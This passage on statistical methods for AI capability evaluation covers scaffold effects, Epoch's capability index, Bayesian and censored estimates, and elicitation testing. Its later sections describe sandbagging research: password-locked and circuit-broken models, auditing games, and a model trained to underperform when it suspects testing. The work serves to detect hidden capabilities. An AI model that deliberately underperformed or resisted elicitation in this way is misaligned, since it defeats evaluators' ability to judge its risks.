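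Running one model in both scaffolds helps somewhat. If the evaluator also tests B in the first scaffold, the estimated scaffold effect is 0.08 logits, and A's predicted score in the second scaffold is 42%. A's actual score there is 55%. The prediction is too low because it assumes that there is no interaction between model and scaffold, and the evaluator can detect one only by running A in the second scaffold.

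McFadyen and colleagues tested every combination of model, benchmark and feedback in their main experiment, which lets them separate the effects of model, feedback and budget. They used only one scaffold, so they can't estimate its effect, and they note that a comparable set-up doesn't guarantee that each model performs as well as it can. A cheaper way to include scaffolds than testing every combination would be to run every model in its usual scaffold on all tasks, and in a second one on a random fifth of them. That would add about 20% to the cost of using one scaffold.

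Bayesian software will produce separate estimates for model and scaffold even without any crossed runs, but the split then comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions.

### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues write the expected score of model m on benchmark b as:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

σ is the logistic S-curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Benchmarks with questions of similar difficulty tend to have steep slopes. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, explains the trade-off: such a benchmark detects small differences between models near its own level but almost none elsewhere.

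The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark combinations. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks make the rest comparable. If every model tested on two benchmarks scores lower on the second, the fit rates the second as harder and estimates a higher capability for a given score on it, including for models tested only on that benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark scores. They then chose the values of C, D and α that minimised the squared errors, with a small penalty on large values.

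Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions the same, as does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the current number of benchmarks at 41. The fit is now Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown (the prior) and narrows it with the data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that each model's ECI is the average of the remaining range, with an interval that contains 90% of the probability. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end gives little information about its capability. The two anchor models have no uncertainty of their own, so every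 other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The same ECI gain can look very different on two benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

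The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so researchers can compare ECI with compute without circularity. As a check, Ho and colleagues compared the capability estimates with METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

The equation has no scaffold term, however. If a developer reports all its scores using an unusually good scaffold, the fit attributes the benefit to the model. A scaffold that added 0.61 logits on every benchmark would raise the model's score by about 3 ECI points if every benchmark's slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's, and by about 8 if every slope were as shallow as WeirdML's. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that is 2.5 to 6.5 months of progress.

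Treating each set-up as a separate benchmark can remove part of this error. OpenAI changed the set-up of its CTF tests between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI keeps the two sets of results apart in its cyber index, which in effect gives each version its own difficulty. This corrects for the average effect of the change but not for a set-up that suits some models better than others.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the same method with different data. According to a third-party page of notes on Epoch AI, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. An error in linking the two sets could move all Claude models up or down relative to other companies' models while hardly changing the gaps between Claude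 models. Outsiders can't check the fit, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's post, had to read the first published scores off a plot.

Anthropic uses overall acceleration to check whether AI systems could be speeding up AI research. If general capabilities aren't improving faster, AI systems are probably not speeding up research much. Faster improvement doesn't show that they are, because it could also come from more staff, better tools or more compute, and the index can't be used to separate these causes.

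### What a single index hides

The ECI equation gives a model with higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark, so it can't represent two models that each beat the other on some benchmarks. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives the extreme example that most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The post replaces the single capability with four skills.

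The errors of the single-index fit show how developers specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for skills such as these, each from the benchmarks in one area. It takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

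Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general ECI contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so it is only indirect evidence about hacking ability. To build a cyber index, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks and refit the whole set. It describes no such index for computer use. A model trained mainly to operate desktops could have a low general ECI, and would have none if it had fewer than four suitable scores.

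Epoch AI scales each domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the domain indices can't show whether cyber ability is growing faster than mathematical ability. Epoch AI used the cyber index to look at a sudden jump by one model, Mythos Preview, which the scaling can still reveal.

Even the general scale depends on the choice of curve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The post also suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain why growth in both the ECI and time horizons sped up in 2024.

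### Few tasks and repeated runs

Agent tests are expensive, so evaluators often run a few tasks several times each. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks make 100 results, but these may contain much less information than 100 results from different tasks. Suppose an agent always solves five of the ten tasks and never the other five, for a score of 50%. Treating the 100 results as independent gives a standard error of 5 points. But if the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks in general, the standard error is about 16 points, because there are only ten tasks.

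*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's software for such data. The software fits a logistic model with several levels: attempts within tasks, tasks within areas such as cryptography, and areas within benchmarks. The evaluator can also add terms for the scaffold or the amount of reasoning. The model pools information across levels, which keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

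Suppose an agent solves 40% of security tasks overall but fails all five cryptography tasks. An estimate from those five alone would be 0%, which is too pessimistic after so few attempts. Ignoring the subject and using 40% would be too optimistic. If results in the other areas carry as much weight as ten more attempts, the estimate is:

(0 + 0.4 × 10) / (5 + 10) ≈ 27%

After 50 failures on 50 cryptography tasks, the estimate would fall to 7%. HiBayES does a more elaborate version of this calculation and estimates from the data how much weight to give the other areas. It gives them little weight if success rates vary widely between areas.

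The result is a range of probabilities, which is useful when a safety policy depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% limit, where it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. If an agent solves 4 of 20 tasks (20%), and all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, there is still a 37% chance that its true rate is above 25%.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later study with HiBayES, compared hierarchical modelling with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. Both methods account for the nesting, but on an agent benchmark the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

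The advantage over simpler methods can be small when there is enough data. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) also used multilevel models to estimate the difficulty of individual questions. CAISI reports that, when well specified, these models gave similar accuracy estimates to methods without a regression but estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. They also rest on more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

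For repeated attempts at pass-or-fail tasks, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a simpler Bayesian estimate. If all success rates are equally plausible beforehand, it is:

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

An agent that fails all three of its attempts gets an estimated success rate of 20%, with a wide interval around it. The evaluator can run more attempts until the interval is narrow enough.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a toolkit for small samples that uses conventional rather than Bayesian statistics, although one of its recommendations favours Bayesian intervals. It argues that reporting no uncertainty at all is a far greater risk.

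A statistical model that shares information across skills pulls unusual results towards the average, which can be a problem in safety testing. If an agent is exceptionally good at one dangerous skill and mediocre at everything else, the model will underestimate that skill until it has enough data on it.

### Runs stopped by the budget

An agent that runs out of tokens might have succeeded with more. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who leave a study before it ends, and they call such observations censored. A censored fit uses two kinds of information:

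- for a success after t tokens, the probability of succeeding at t
- for an attempt stopped at a cap of c tokens, the probability of needing more than c

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task. Four succeed within 2 million tokens, and the evaluator stops four others at that point to save money. The last two continue to 10 million tokens, and one of them succeeds. Counting the four stopped attempts as failures gives a success rate of 50%. But six attempts were still unsolved at 2 million tokens, and half of those allowed to continue succeeded. The estimated chance of not succeeding within 10 million tokens is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which gives an estimated success rate of 70%.

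With only two continued attempts, that estimate is very uncertain. It also assumes that the stopped attempts were as likely to succeed as the continued ones. If the evaluator stopped those four because they looked hopeless, the 70% estimate is too high.

AISI estimates time horizons on its security tasks by fitting a logistic curve to censored success rates, with a penalty on extreme values. Such a penalty is useful when a model solves almost every task, because the data then barely constrain how steep the curve is or how far to the right it lies.

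If every attempt has the same token cap, the data don't show what happens above it. Estimates above the cap depend entirely on the shape of the fitted curve, and two curves that agree up to 50 million tokens can differ widely at 500 million. Some tasks may also be beyond the model at any budget, and researchers can't distinguish these from tasks it would solve with more tokens until the cap is high enough.

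Evaluators also need to record why each attempt ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, many attempts without feedback stopped because the agent kept repeating an answer, so treating them as unfinished would overestimate the benefit of more tokens.

### Estimating rare successes

Some abilities matter even if an agent shows them only once in a thousand attempts. Estimating such a low success rate by counting successes would take thousands of full runs. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods that need fewer full runs.

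The milestone method divides the task into stages and starts the agent at the beginning of each one, as if it had completed the earlier stages. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product:

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage n | stage n − 1)

If an agent has a 20% chance of passing each of four stages, it completes the whole task on average once in 625 attempts. With the milestone method, 50 short runs of each stage, or 200 in total, would produce about ten successes per stage, enough for a rough estimate of that rate.

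The second method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks on which an agent fails even with milestones. At each step, the model produces several possible actions, ranked by how probable it finds them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the option ranked i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by:

1 / (i × (i + 1))

The factors for the first three options are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and the factors for all possible ranks add up to 1. So the expert's help lowers the estimate more when the useful action is further down the list.

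*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on tasks that the agents could sometimes complete, to compare the estimates with actual success rates. The ten tasks, mostly from the GAIA benchmark, involved running code and solving logic and mathematics questions. GPT-4o attempted most of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted easier ones. For the milestone test, the agents made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs of each milestone.

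When a success had to pass every milestone in order, the true success rate was outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for only one task. When only the final answer had to be right, the true rate was outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

The method can underestimate an agent's success rate because agents can succeed by other routes. If an agent completes the planned sequence 5% of the time and succeeds another 15% of the time by skipping a milestone, the method estimates 5% when the true rate is 20%. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should suit the method. They expect larger errors on work such as debugging a big program, where the steps can reasonably be done in many orders.

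Expert best-of-N did worse. Its estimates correlated weakly with the true success rates and were always too low. The method halves the estimate at every step even if the expert always accepts the model's first choice, so an agent that never fails a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024.

A third approach calculates how likely the model is to produce one particular human-written solution. *Analyzing DeepMind's probabilistic methods*, a longer post on the same work, notes that this gives only a lower bound on the model's chance of solving the task, possibly many orders of magnitude too low, because it ignores every other solution.

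In a safety test, underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a task from Phuong and colleagues in which the agent had to implement a research paper. The task had four milestones, and two Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. The published upper bound on the chance of success was below 1 in 2,700.

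That figure depends heavily on the prior and on how the evaluators divided up the task. If all success rates are equally plausible beforehand, ten failures at a milestone give an average estimate of 1 in 12. Multiplying across four such milestones gives about 1 in 21,000 for the whole task. Dividing the same task into eight milestones, with ten failures at each, would give 1 in 430 million, even though the agent completed no milestones in either case.

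*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* adds that a prepared starting point may not resemble the state the agent would reach on its own. An agent that starts from a tidy human solution may find the next stage easier than it would starting from its own, messier work, or harder because it doesn't know how the earlier work was done.

Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from physics and engineering for simulating rare events. In weighted ensemble sampling, for example, the evaluator copies promising runs, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights so that the final estimate remains correct.

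### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert them into a common unit, training compute. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
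3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The training should be compute-optimal in every case, so that C is the least compute that could achieve the score. Suppose ten times the training compute adds 10 points and a better scaffold adds 15. The compute-equivalent gain is:

10^(15/10) ≈ 32

The scaffold is worth as much as a 32-fold increase in training compute, on this benchmark and at this scale.

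Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They could often estimate only a lower bound on the gain from an improvement, using cases where a smaller model with the improvement beat a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from tool use was more than 20-fold.

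| Improvement | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics and dates | more than 20× | unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning prompts | Many benchmarks | more than 9× | 10× |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Short programming problems | more than 10× | about 80× |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Mathematics | more than 26× | 200× |
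| InstructGPT training | Following instructions | more than 3,900× | unchanged |

The gain doesn't include the cost of using the improvement. A model using LATS may match one trained with ten times the compute, but each task costs about 80 times as much to run. Davidson and colleagues found too little data to calculate a gain for two other scaffolds.

Small errors in the compute slope cause large errors in the estimated compute-equivalent gain. If ten times the compute might add anywhere from 7 to 13 points, the scaffold's 15-point improvement is equivalent to using between 14 and 139 times the compute.

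Near a benchmark's ceiling, points stop being a sensible unit. Take the same gains of 10 points from tenfold compute and 15 from the scaffold, but calculate with log-odds on an S-curve:

| Starting score | With ten times the compute | With the scaffold | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 55% | 31× |
| 80% | 90% | 95% | 83× |
| 85% | 95% | 100% | infinite |

No amount of compute produces a score of exactly 100% on the S-curve. Log-odds give more reasonable answers than percentage points over most of the range, but near 100% a single task can change the result greatly.

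The method also fails if training compute can't produce the skill. A model without internet access can't know this morning's news, however long it was trained. A browser lets it answer, so no amount of training compute C′ would achieve the same score without one. InstructGPT's huge gain is a milder case. Training on web text is a poor way to teach a model to follow instructions, so matching even a modest amount of direct training takes an enormous amount of compute. That direct training produced no gain on many other language benchmarks.

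A gain on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of the gain on another. Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 1.6 logits. If a tenfold increase in compute adds one logit, roughly the slope for Qwen3 on cyber tasks, that gain would match the effect of about 40 times the compute. On METR's tasks, Claude Code gave the model almost no advantage.

### Choosing a method

Evaluators can combine several of these methods in one hierarchical model. If they recorded every attempt separately, the model can include scaffold terms and treat attempts stopped by the budget as censored. The upper-quantile regression that Zhang and colleagues used to estimate attainable scores needs data on far more models than most agent benchmarks cover.

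| Method | Data needed | Main bias | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model with scaffold terms | Each model in at least two scaffolds | Misses any interaction left out of the equation | Comparing models across set-ups |
| ECI or AECI | Many models with overlapping benchmarks | Credits good scaffolds and benchmark-specific training to general capability | Detecting changes in the overall pace of progress |
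| Hierarchical Bayesian model | The result of every attempt, sorted by task and area | Pulls exceptional results towards the average | Small test sets with repeated runs |
| Censored fit | Tokens used and the reason each attempt ended | Too high if the stopped attempts had little chance | Correcting for low or unequal budgets |
| Milestones | A realistic starting point for every stage | Too low if the agent can take another route | Finding the stage at which an agent fails |
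| Expert best-of-N | An expert to review options at every step | Far too low | Showing that a rare success is possible |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Scores at several levels of compute in one model family | Extreme near a ceiling or for skills that compute teaches poorly | Rough comparisons in the middle of the S-curve |

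## Testing whether elicitation reaches a model's full capability

Statistical methods can correct for a known scaffold or token budget, but not for a better prompt that nobody has tried. One success shows that a model can do a task. A failure shows only that it failed with that prompt, scaffold and budget. If an agent fails n independent attempts in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly:

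3 / n

A hundred straight failures put a model's success rate below about 3%, but only for the set-up tested. With a different prompt, the rate could be 80%. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview, the model did no better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on its capabilities.

Researchers can't try every possible prompt, so they test elicitation methods by hiding an ability in a model and checking which methods reveal it.

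### Hiding an ability behind a password

*Password-locked models*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed training models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran the main early experiments in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable model to give good answers when it saw the password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated a 1-billion-parameter one. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password.

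On tasks with long written answers, such as coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

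Models trained on poor demonstrations, in this case answers from the weaker Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Evaluators have the same problem with any model that is better at a task than the people writing the demonstrations.

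Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but the locked model has to succeed occasionally so that there is something to reward. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. A model that is right 10% of the time would give about 64 correct answers per round, while one that is right once in 10,000 attempts would give none in 94% of rounds. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak 1-billion-parameter model.

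### The Elicitation Game and later tests

The Elicitation Game (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods and added "circuit-broken" models, which also divert their internal activity when the password is missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden ability in this comparison, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. They add that only fine-tuning worked on code generation, and that Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

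Fine-tuning worked much less well on the same kinds of locked Mistral models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). In the table, "base" models had only been pretrained before they were locked, while "instruct" models had also been trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
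|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Adding random noise to the model's parameters | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

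The last row shows the researchers' own method, which adjusts only the parts of the network whose links to related parts weaken most when the model underperforms.

Too few demonstrations may explain the poor fine-tuning results. Niyigaba and colleagues used small sets, in some tests only 4 or 16 examples, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. But the best prompting method also varied between models. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told ordinary models to answer badly and put five worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 73%, but lowered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's score from 24% to 16%. An evaluator who tried only that method would have reached opposite conclusions about the two models.

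Le and colleagues found that steering can work if it is done differently. Earlier attempts added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. Their method finds the direction v in which this activity differs most clearly between honest answers and underperformance, then sets the position along that direction to its honest value, t:

new activity = old activity − (old position along v) × v + t × v

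In one small Qwen model, the position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. The ability returned abruptly at about +31, roughly 61% of the way from locked to unlocked. Setting the position to zero, only 29% of the way, recovered about a quarter of the lost performance. Setting it to the honest value recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance across eleven password-locked models. On the models released with The Elicitation Game, this second intervention recovered 94% and 99% for two Mistral models but only 44% for a Gemma model, and it failed on circuit-broken models.

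This is a strong result about how such locks work, but it is less useful to an evaluator. The method requires examples of the model's internal activity when it answers honestly, and the researchers got these from the password-locked models by using the password. An evaluator would first have to find another situation in which the model is known to answer honestly.

### Evaluators who don't know which models are locked

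*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test run by staff from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks, and another team had to identify those two.

"Cedar", a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on most tasks. "Oak", which started from the same large model, underperformed only on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school security tasks. Its password was two-space indentation in the tool descriptions, and it did better with that than with the usual four spaces. The other three models were not set up to underperform, although two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the evaluators.

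The evaluators first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, suspected all three honest ones and judged only Cedar fit to deploy. Some prompts raised the honest models' scores as much as they raised Cedar's.

The evaluators then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. One correct demonstration of a task was enough to raise Cedar above its unlocked score on that task, and they identified it. They ran out of time before training Oak on a CTF task, but a later check showed that one demonstration would have raised its score by about 35 points. Training Oak on other kinds of task didn't help, so the demonstrations have to come from the kind of task being evaluated.

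Fine-tuning was better at recovering ability than at detecting sandbagging, because it also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging. One gained 10 points on hard science questions. This gain is a false alarm in a test for sandbagging, but it helps in estimating a model's best score. Fine-tuning can also make a score too high. After one demonstration of tic-tac-toe, most models won or drew nearly every game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the demonstrated moves.

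### How realistic the artificial cases are

Password-locked models are most like a model that has a skill but gets a bad prompt, because in both cases the right input brings the skill out without teaching it. But Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the hidden task before locking them, so the skill may be easier to elicit than one a model picked up incidentally in pretraining. In a small experiment with toy models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

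The resemblance is weaker for a model that has had little practice with a tool, because fine-tuning may teach it something new instead of revealing what it could already do. Oak's result shows how hard it is to separate these effects. The password raised its CTF score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from one demonstration must have come from something other than unlocking the model. The evaluators also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement, which would have inflated the gain somewhat.

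Awareness of being tested is the hardest case to imitate. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer wrongly when the prompt suggested an evaluation. It scored 85% without such a hint and 4% with hints whose wording it had not seen in training. Guessing would give about 25% on a multiple-choice test, so the model was clearly avoiding the right answers. A capable model hiding an ability would probably produce a less suspicious score, as Cedar's imitation of a weaker model did.

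Such a model might also resist elicitation. Taylor and colleagues note that it could perform well whenever it thinks it is being trained and still underperform elsewhere. It could also avoid good answers so consistently that reinforcement learning has none to reward. But a model without a trained-in password may have to reason about when to underperform, and its written reasoning could reveal this. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag in a reliably undetectable way without special training, though they give no strong assurance of this.

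### Finding and fixing avoidable failures

Most underperformance has duller causes, and evaluators can find many of them by reading transcripts. In its guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) recommends improving the agent on a set of development tasks, running it on separate test tasks and then sorting the remaining failures into three groups:

| Type of failure | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
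| Spurious | The agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left | Fix it and rerun, correct the run and let it continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it on the development tasks, then accept failures on the test |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it in either way, but be consistent |

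A failure is probably spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and if the agent keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. Deciding which failures are spurious takes some judgement, so METR suggests that a third party review the transcripts. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks is another warning sign, because the agent may be overfitted to the development tasks.

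AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds checks on the experiment itself, such as a proper baseline, a pilot study and a record of methods that didn't help. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* estimates that an experienced small team could do this level of elicitation within a month, but warns that finding and correcting failures in the test runs may take a lot of labour.

METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team then looks for one. If it quickly raises the score from 40% to 60%, the first team's elicitation was poor. A gain of only 2 points is reassuring, unless both teams used similar methods. Retesting an old model with newer methods is a similar check. A first test can miss much of a model's capability, as Claude Opus 4.5's higher CORE-Bench score in Claude Code showed.

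### From 30% to a range

Suppose an agent succeeds on 30 of 100 attempts. Reviewers read the 70 failed transcripts to estimate what the agent would have scored without avoidable mistakes.

In METR's tests of GPT-4o, reviewers classed 78 of 152 failed runs (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as trade-offs. METR then took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. In each, staff went back to that point, sampled new actions until one didn't contain the mistake, and let the run continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

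In the example, 51% of the 70 failures is about 36 attempts. If a share q of them would succeed once corrected, the new score is:

30% + q × 36%

| Assumption | q | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| No corrected attempt succeeds | 0 | 30% |
| Lower end of the 95% interval for 4 out of 10 | 0.12 | 34% |
| METR's result | 0.40 | 44% |
| Upper end of the interval | 0.74 | 57% |
| Every corrected attempt succeeds | 1 | 66% |

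A reasonable report would therefore give an estimate of 44%, with a range of 34% to 57%. METR's guidelines allow counting every spurious failure as a success, which gives 66%. That number is better read as a cautious upper estimate for this group of failures.

The range leaves out some uncertainty. METR chose a type of mistake that looked easy to correct, so other spurious failures might be harder to fix. But three of the six corrected runs that still failed got stuck repeating the same action, which a better scaffold might also fix. Some failed runs would also have succeeded by luck if METR had restarted them without correcting anything, so a fair test would include such restarts for comparison.

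### Allowing for ability nobody has found

Correcting visible mistakes doesn't account for elicitation methods that someone may invent later. If the result will decide whether a model is safe to release, evaluators can add a margin for such methods. In the evaluation protocol that METR (2024) published alongside its guidelines, evaluators measure a score, adjust it for further elicitation or training, and compare the adjusted score with a threshold set in advance.

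One way to choose the margin is to measure past improvements, such as the 8 points that METR's own work added to its GPT-4 agent. METR concluded that large further gains may be hard to get from a model already trained competently as an agent, but it had only limited access to the model and expected substantial room for improvement.

Adding 8 points to the top of the range in the example gives 65%. If the safety threshold is 60%, the measured score of 30% and the whole corrected range are below it, but the adjusted score is above it. The margin therefore decides the outcome, and the report should list it separately:

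- measured score: 30%
- estimate after correcting avoidable failures: 44% (34% to 57%)
- margin for further elicitation: 8 points, based on one earlier experiment
- score compared with the threshold: 65%

It should also state what the margin covers. An 8-point margin for another few months of work on prompts and tools would not cover the gains from someone stealing the model and fine-tuning it. Some of METR's 8 points may also have come from fixing the same kinds of mistakes that the corrected range already accounts for, in which case the example counts those points twice.

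Margins can also be expressed in training compute. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Given the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured within model families, an increase of that size would multiply a model's time horizon by about 2 to 4. A model with a measured horizon of one hour could then have a true horizon of about two to four hours.

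These numbers can be criticized as guesses. METR calls its own elicitation advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and says in its protocol that it has no mapping from scores to precautions that it feels able to defend. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* also warns that it contains a lot of guesswork. A developer could exploit this uncertainty by choosing a small margin after seeing the score.

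Leaving out the margin is also a guess, because comparing the raw score with the threshold assumes that nobody will ever get a higher score from the model. The GPT-4o corrections and the CORE-Bench result are evidence against that assumption. A rough margin chosen before the test is more defensible, and later retests can show whether it was large enough. For example, an 8-point margin is too small if models tested last year typically gain 15 points with this year's methods.

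### How large a budget is enough

Evaluators also have to decide when a larger token budget would no longer change their conclusions. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve at all, has stopped growing. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

| Token budget | Tasks solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
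| 5 million | 40 | 30% |
| 10 million | 52 | 39% |
| 20 million | 58 | 45% |
| 50 million | 59 | 52% |

Reach has almost stopped growing at 20 million tokens, so that budget is enough to show which tasks the model can do. The success rate is still rising at that point, so measuring how reliably the model does them takes a larger budget. AISI therefore reports both reach and success rate against the token budget. Evaluators have to work out the minimum budget again for new models and harder tasks.

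A flat curve shows only that tokens no longer limit the agent. A model like Cedar, which imitates a weaker model, could level off at the weaker model's score. Evaluators need to run the other checks before treating a plateau as the limit of a model's ability.

AISI also wants to forecast high-budget results from runs with smaller token budgets, though it still lists this as an open question. One possible approach is to run every task with a small budget and a random sample of tasks with a large one. For 100 tasks, one attempt at each with a budget of 50 million tokens could use up to 5 billion tokens. Running all 100 with 5 million tokens each, and ten of them again with 50 million, would use at most 1 billion.

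However, the sample could easily miss the tasks that need a large token budget. If 8% of the tasks need more than 10 million tokens, as in AISI's security tests, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of containing none of them. Sampling only from tasks that the agent failed at the low budget would make it more likely to include some.
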